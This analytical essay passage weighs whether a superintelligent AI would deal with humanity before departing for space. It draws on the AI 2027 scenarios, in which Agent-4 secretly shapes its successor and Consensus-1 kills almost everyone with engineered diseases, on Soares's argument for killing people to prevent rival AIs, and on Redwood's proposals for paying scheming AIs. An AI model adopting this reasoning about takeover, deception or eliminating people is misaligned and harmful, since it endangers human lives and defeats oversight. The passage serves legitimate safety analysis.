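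This last argument works much better against strong care than against slight care. Suppose half of the AIs able to take over care a great deal about people, which makes them a tenth as likely to try, and the other half don't care at all. Only one takeover in eleven would leave a caring AI in charge. But if the first half care only at the level of a billionth, they have no real reason to hold back, and they would carry out half of all takeovers. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI didn't care very much, but it would be little evidence about whether the AI cared slightly, unless slight care is also hard to produce.

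An AI's concern for people would also have to last while the AI rebuilt itself. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives about even odds that a language model able to reason about its goals would end up serving only its strongest one. A commenter on Soares's post instead expects AIs with untidy principles to build successors that respect those principles, including any against trampling on others. If an AI redesigned itself 100 times, and each redesign had a 1% chance of dropping a priority this small, the priority would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. An AI that noticed this danger could protect its concern for people as it protects its other goals, but only if it thought the concern was worth the effort.

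## Whether the machines would deal with humanity before they left

A machine that cares slightly about people might still have to act against them to get into space. Departure stories usually skip this stage. Samantha says goodbye and leaves, and Golem stops talking. A real machine would need rockets, and mines, power stations and chip factories to build them. All of these are on Earth, and people own them.

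### Why industry on Earth comes first

At first the machine would need human workers too. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the term *industrial explosion* for the growth that could follow once AI takes charge of physical production. *The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) begins with AI systems that tell human workers what to do. Later, robots build the factories that build more robots, and growth no longer depends on the number of available workers.

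Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, estimated how fast the robots' economy could grow. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and assumed that labour was free. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he estimates that it would double in roughly a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, compared with about twenty years for the world economy now. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the hard part is making robots that can do the labour.

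Growth might also be faster than Binder estimates. Hadshar and Davidson treat the speed at which living things multiply as an upper limit on growth, and some insects can double their numbers in weeks. One reader objected that evolution need not have produced the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's top speed is not a limit for robots.

Today's robots are far behind all this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts 2025 production of humanoid robots at about 16,000. Output had been doubling every six months, but the current supply of precision gears would cap it at around 500,000 a year.

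### A scenario in which Earth fills up

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows an industrial explosion to its end. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI, Agent-4, that its safety team suspects of working against the company. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. By 2028 the successor is running special economic zones, where it gives human workers detailed instructions through smart glasses and pays them extremely well. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month. That is 750 times the rate at which humanoid robots were made in 2025, and the recent trend would reach it only in about 2030. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's total includes many kinds of robots.

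In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to replace both AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. It is a compromise between the two AIs, though people think it will serve both countries. The zones spread around the world, and most people live in luxury on a basic income. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months, Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps. Then it releases a dozen engineered diseases and kills almost everyone within hours. Robots scan the brains of the dead in case they are worth studying or reviving.

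Only then do the machines spread throughout the solar system. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun, and data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover Earth. A few trillion tons is about a millionth of the mass of the asteroid belt. The belt's resources do not protect people, because the conflict is over the place where the machines are building.

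The timetable looks too fast, even on the scenario's own terms. Its economy speeds up by about thirty times, which would mean doubling every seven or eight months. Even if the robots used as much power as all of humanity at the start of 2029, a generous assumption, they would use only about four times as much by the spring of 2030. Solar panels covering a fifth of the Sahara could supply that. The robots would need several more doublings before they had to build on the prairies, though a later date wouldn't change the order of events.

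Levin expects people to resist if they see machines ruining their surroundings. In the scenario, people don't resist, because Consensus-1 already has governments and the media on its side, and by late 2029 most diseases are curable and poverty has ended. Consensus-1 also waits unusually long before it turns on people, because waiting makes success more certain. People could therefore learn little from the machine's good behaviour about what it would do when it ran out of room.

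A machine could leave Earth without filling it first. Shubov's self-replicating factory would start at around 9,000 tonnes, or about 45 loads for SpaceX's Starship. A patient machine could send one to the Moon and let its industry grow there. The factory would have to make everything it needed, including chips, or the machine would still depend on whoever ran the chip plants on Earth. The machine would also start with much less industry than it could use on Earth.

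People could insist that machines grow in space rather than on Earth, but Binder argues that competition makes this restraint unstable. If one country's industry doubled every year while another's stood still, the first would be about a thousand times larger after a decade. A country that made its machines build slowly on the Moon would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

### Rivals built by the people left behind

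Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a machine would also have reason to deal with people before it left, because people who have just built one superintelligence can build another, and the new one could be a real threat even if people were not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every secret project, because they would do their best to fool the monitors.

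The danger from a rival depends on the size of the first machine's lead. If the first machine doubles its industry every year, and a rival starts ten years later and grows at the same rate, the rival will always be about a thousandth of its size. A thousandth of the reachable resources is still a million times the billionth that Greenblatt thinks it would take to preserve Earth. A machine that wanted as much as possible would therefore care far more about preventing a rival than about the resources needed to spare people. A machine with modest wants would be the most likely to leave quietly, but it would also have the most to fear from the people it left behind, because it would stop growing and a rival they built would overtake it.

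But a machine can prevent rivals without killing anyone. Christiano's estimate that an advanced civilisation could control people with much less than a trillionth of its resources applies here too. Shulman added that it could run several superintelligent police for every human being, since they would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive. He assumed very efficient computers. Even if each officer used a kilowatt, somewhat more than one of today's AI chips uses, ten for every person would need 80 trillion watts, a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

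It is also four times as much power as humanity uses now, so a machine that had just taken over couldn't yet power such a force. It could watch chip factories and large data centres instead of individual people. That would work for a while, but people already own many computers, and better software might eventually let them build something dangerous with those. Soares's argument is strongest in this early period, when the machine can kill people but can't yet supervise them all. If it could contain them until its industry had grown, it would no longer need to kill them for safety.

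The machine would leave police behind, though, so it wouldn't really have departed. People would never again be free to build a mind that could challenge it, though they might govern themselves in every other respect, much as they do under the Eschaton in *Singularity Sky*.

### What its makers would do next

If the machine left without doing anything to stop them, its makers would probably build another, because they would still have their customers, their data centres and most of what they had learnt, but no AI to sell. Yudkowsky makes this argument in MIRI's essay on sunlight about an AI that escapes into the woods, and it applies equally to one that goes off to live quietly on Ceres. He compares such an AI to people who stop working after making a million dollars, whose existence didn't prevent Elon Musk from existing.

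A single peaceful departure therefore settles little. Suppose each new superintelligence had a 90% chance of leaving without harming anyone. The chance that ten in a row would do so is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

and for twenty in a row it is 12%. These figures assume that the machines are independent, which they wouldn't be. If they all came from similar training, they might all leave. But a company that had lost an expensive machine would change the training to make the next one stay, so the first machine's good behaviour would be poor evidence about its replacement. Banks's engineers would face the same problem with perfect AIs that Sublime, and would end up with whatever kind of mind didn't leave.

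Companies might stop after such a strange event, but fear of competitors would push them to continue. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite the warnings, partly because a Chinese company is only two months behind. In the group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American government shuts Agent-4 down and sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor, which soon has more than 300,000 automated researchers improving its own AI. Both scenarios are fiction, but a government could plausibly treat the loss of one machine as a reason to hurry with the next.

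The departing machine could break this cycle by preventing any replacement, but it would then face Soares's choice between policing people and killing them. People could also break the cycle by agreeing not to build another machine. That agreement might be easier to reach after a departure, because everyone would have seen that the makers couldn't control what they had built.

### People who would fight over the launch

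Many people who had no part in building a superintelligence would object to its presence in the asteroid belt. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis forecasts a war over whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly beyond the human one. He expects people to split into Cosmists, who think building artilects is humanity's great task, and Terrans, who think the risk of extinction is too high and will fight to stop artilects from being built. He expects the war to kill billions because it would be fought with the weapons of the later 21st century.

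Moving the work off Earth wouldn't satisfy the Terrans, because a machine that outgrew people on an asteroid could come back, and by then nobody could stop it. The Terrans would have to attack while they still could, and the Cosmists, knowing this, would have to hide the project or strike first. In de Garis's scenario, fear of what the machines might become could lead people to kill one another in enormous numbers before any machine had left the ground, even if the machines weren't hostile.

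People might not divide so neatly. Most would probably want some of what advanced AI offers and fear the rest, and governments might disagree more about who should control it than about whether it should exist. They could also reach an agreement, as the *AI 2027* team now proposes. In its newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to spread the final development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

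Even in this slowdown, growth is roughly 100% a year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. If energy use grew that fast and solar panels supplied all of it, the panels would cover all the ice-free land after about eight years. People would then have a strong reason of their own to send industry into space, and they would have to decide how much of that industry to let machines own.

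### Offering machines a share of space

If people and an AI both want resources, and space has far more than people can use, the two sides might do better to divide them than to fight. An advocate of such deals, quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, says, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." In the ending of *AI 2027* in which people keep control of the American AI, the United States offers China's misaligned AI resources deep in space in return for its cooperation.

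Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes bargaining much sooner. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers. An early schemer has less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and can expect a more capable AI to replace it soon. It might therefore accept payment to admit that it is misaligned, point out security holes and stop sabotaging safety research. That would warn people about later AIs.

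An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue if nobody pays it. Redwood proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The developer would donate money for a particular AI, and most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI and the trustees could then spend the money on anything harmless, such as computing time, a favourite cause or self-replicating space probes.

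Moravec's emigrants also get a payment and a place in space, but they give up their legal rights in exchange. Redwood's AIs would have to do something useful first. The probes are harder to approve than they look, because if a probe's copies kept doubling, a small payment could turn into a claim on the whole solar system. The trustees would need some way to limit the probe's growth after it had left.

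How much the AI would want depends on its alternatives. In Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, people offer an AI half of all future resources. Finnveden guesses that there is a 50% chance they would follow through, and that the AI would halve the value again because it couldn't be sure its evidence was real. The offer is then worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

of future resources, just enough to beat a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. For an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, the share that people have to offer is the chance of a successful takeover divided by the AI's trust in the offer. With 25% trust, the prices are:

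| Chance that a takeover would succeed | Share people must offer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 200%, which is impossible |

An AI strong enough to leave without permission would therefore probably demand more for its cooperation than people could offer. People would have to make the deal while the AI was weak and hope that, once it was strong, it still felt bound by the deal or still stood to gain from keeping it.

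People would have to give up much less in a deal with an AI that has limited wants. Finnveden thinks an AI that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe could probably get it without any formal promise, since it would be enough for one person in a thousand to give it a thousandth of what they owned. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* calls it "super cheap" to buy off such AIs and thinks people would waste a great opportunity if they didn't credibly offer to. But for a more ambitious version, in which a company promises 10% of its shares, Finnveden's rough estimate is that the risk of takeover falls by only about a hundredth of its original size.

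### Why neither side would believe the other

Humans and machines might fight even if a bargain would suit both. Redwood's post borrows an explanation from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational countries go to war when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. They may hide how strong they are, refuse to divide something, or have no way to bind themselves to the settlement. Redwood's writers think the main obstacle to deals with AI is making human promises binding.

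An AI has good reason to doubt those promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable to deception because people have so much control over what AIs see. The developers could fake the contract and the foundation's emails. A commenter on Finnveden's notes adds that they could let the AI reveal what it knows, wipe its memory and run the conversation again without paying. Even honest developers may be promising something they can't give. They can put money in a trust, but they don't own other planets, and another commenter points out that no company can guarantee it will have any say over future resources.

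*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests concentrating on deals that people can visibly complete soon, so that the AI doesn't have to trust a distant promise. That would help with an AI that wants computing time next month, but it rules out most offers of space, because nobody can hand over part of the asteroid belt that soon.

The AI's promises have the opposite problem. People can check them fairly well at first but hardly at all later. While the AI is weak, they can test whether a security hole it reports is real. Redwood's writers hope a share in a future under human control would give it a reason to behave. But once its industry in space had outgrown everything on Earth, that share might look small beside what it could take. People would need something at least as strong as the AI on their side to hold it to a border.

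*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* ends with a treaty under which people keep Earth while Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, go to the stars. According to a reader's comment, Agent-4 may use up to 25% of the resources in space and Deep-2 up to 50%, and people can buy and sell rights to the rest. A third superintelligence, again called Consensus-1, rules Earth and sends robotic police after anyone who takes too much.

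With Consensus-1 as the enforcer, people would need to trust it instead of the machines that leave. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog doubts that they could, because Consensus-1 would be running systems far too complex for its human overseers to audit, so the overseers could only approve its decisions. The reader compares them to someone with a "Toy Steering Wheel" and expects Consensus-1 to give them the impression of control while it runs the planet by its own logic.
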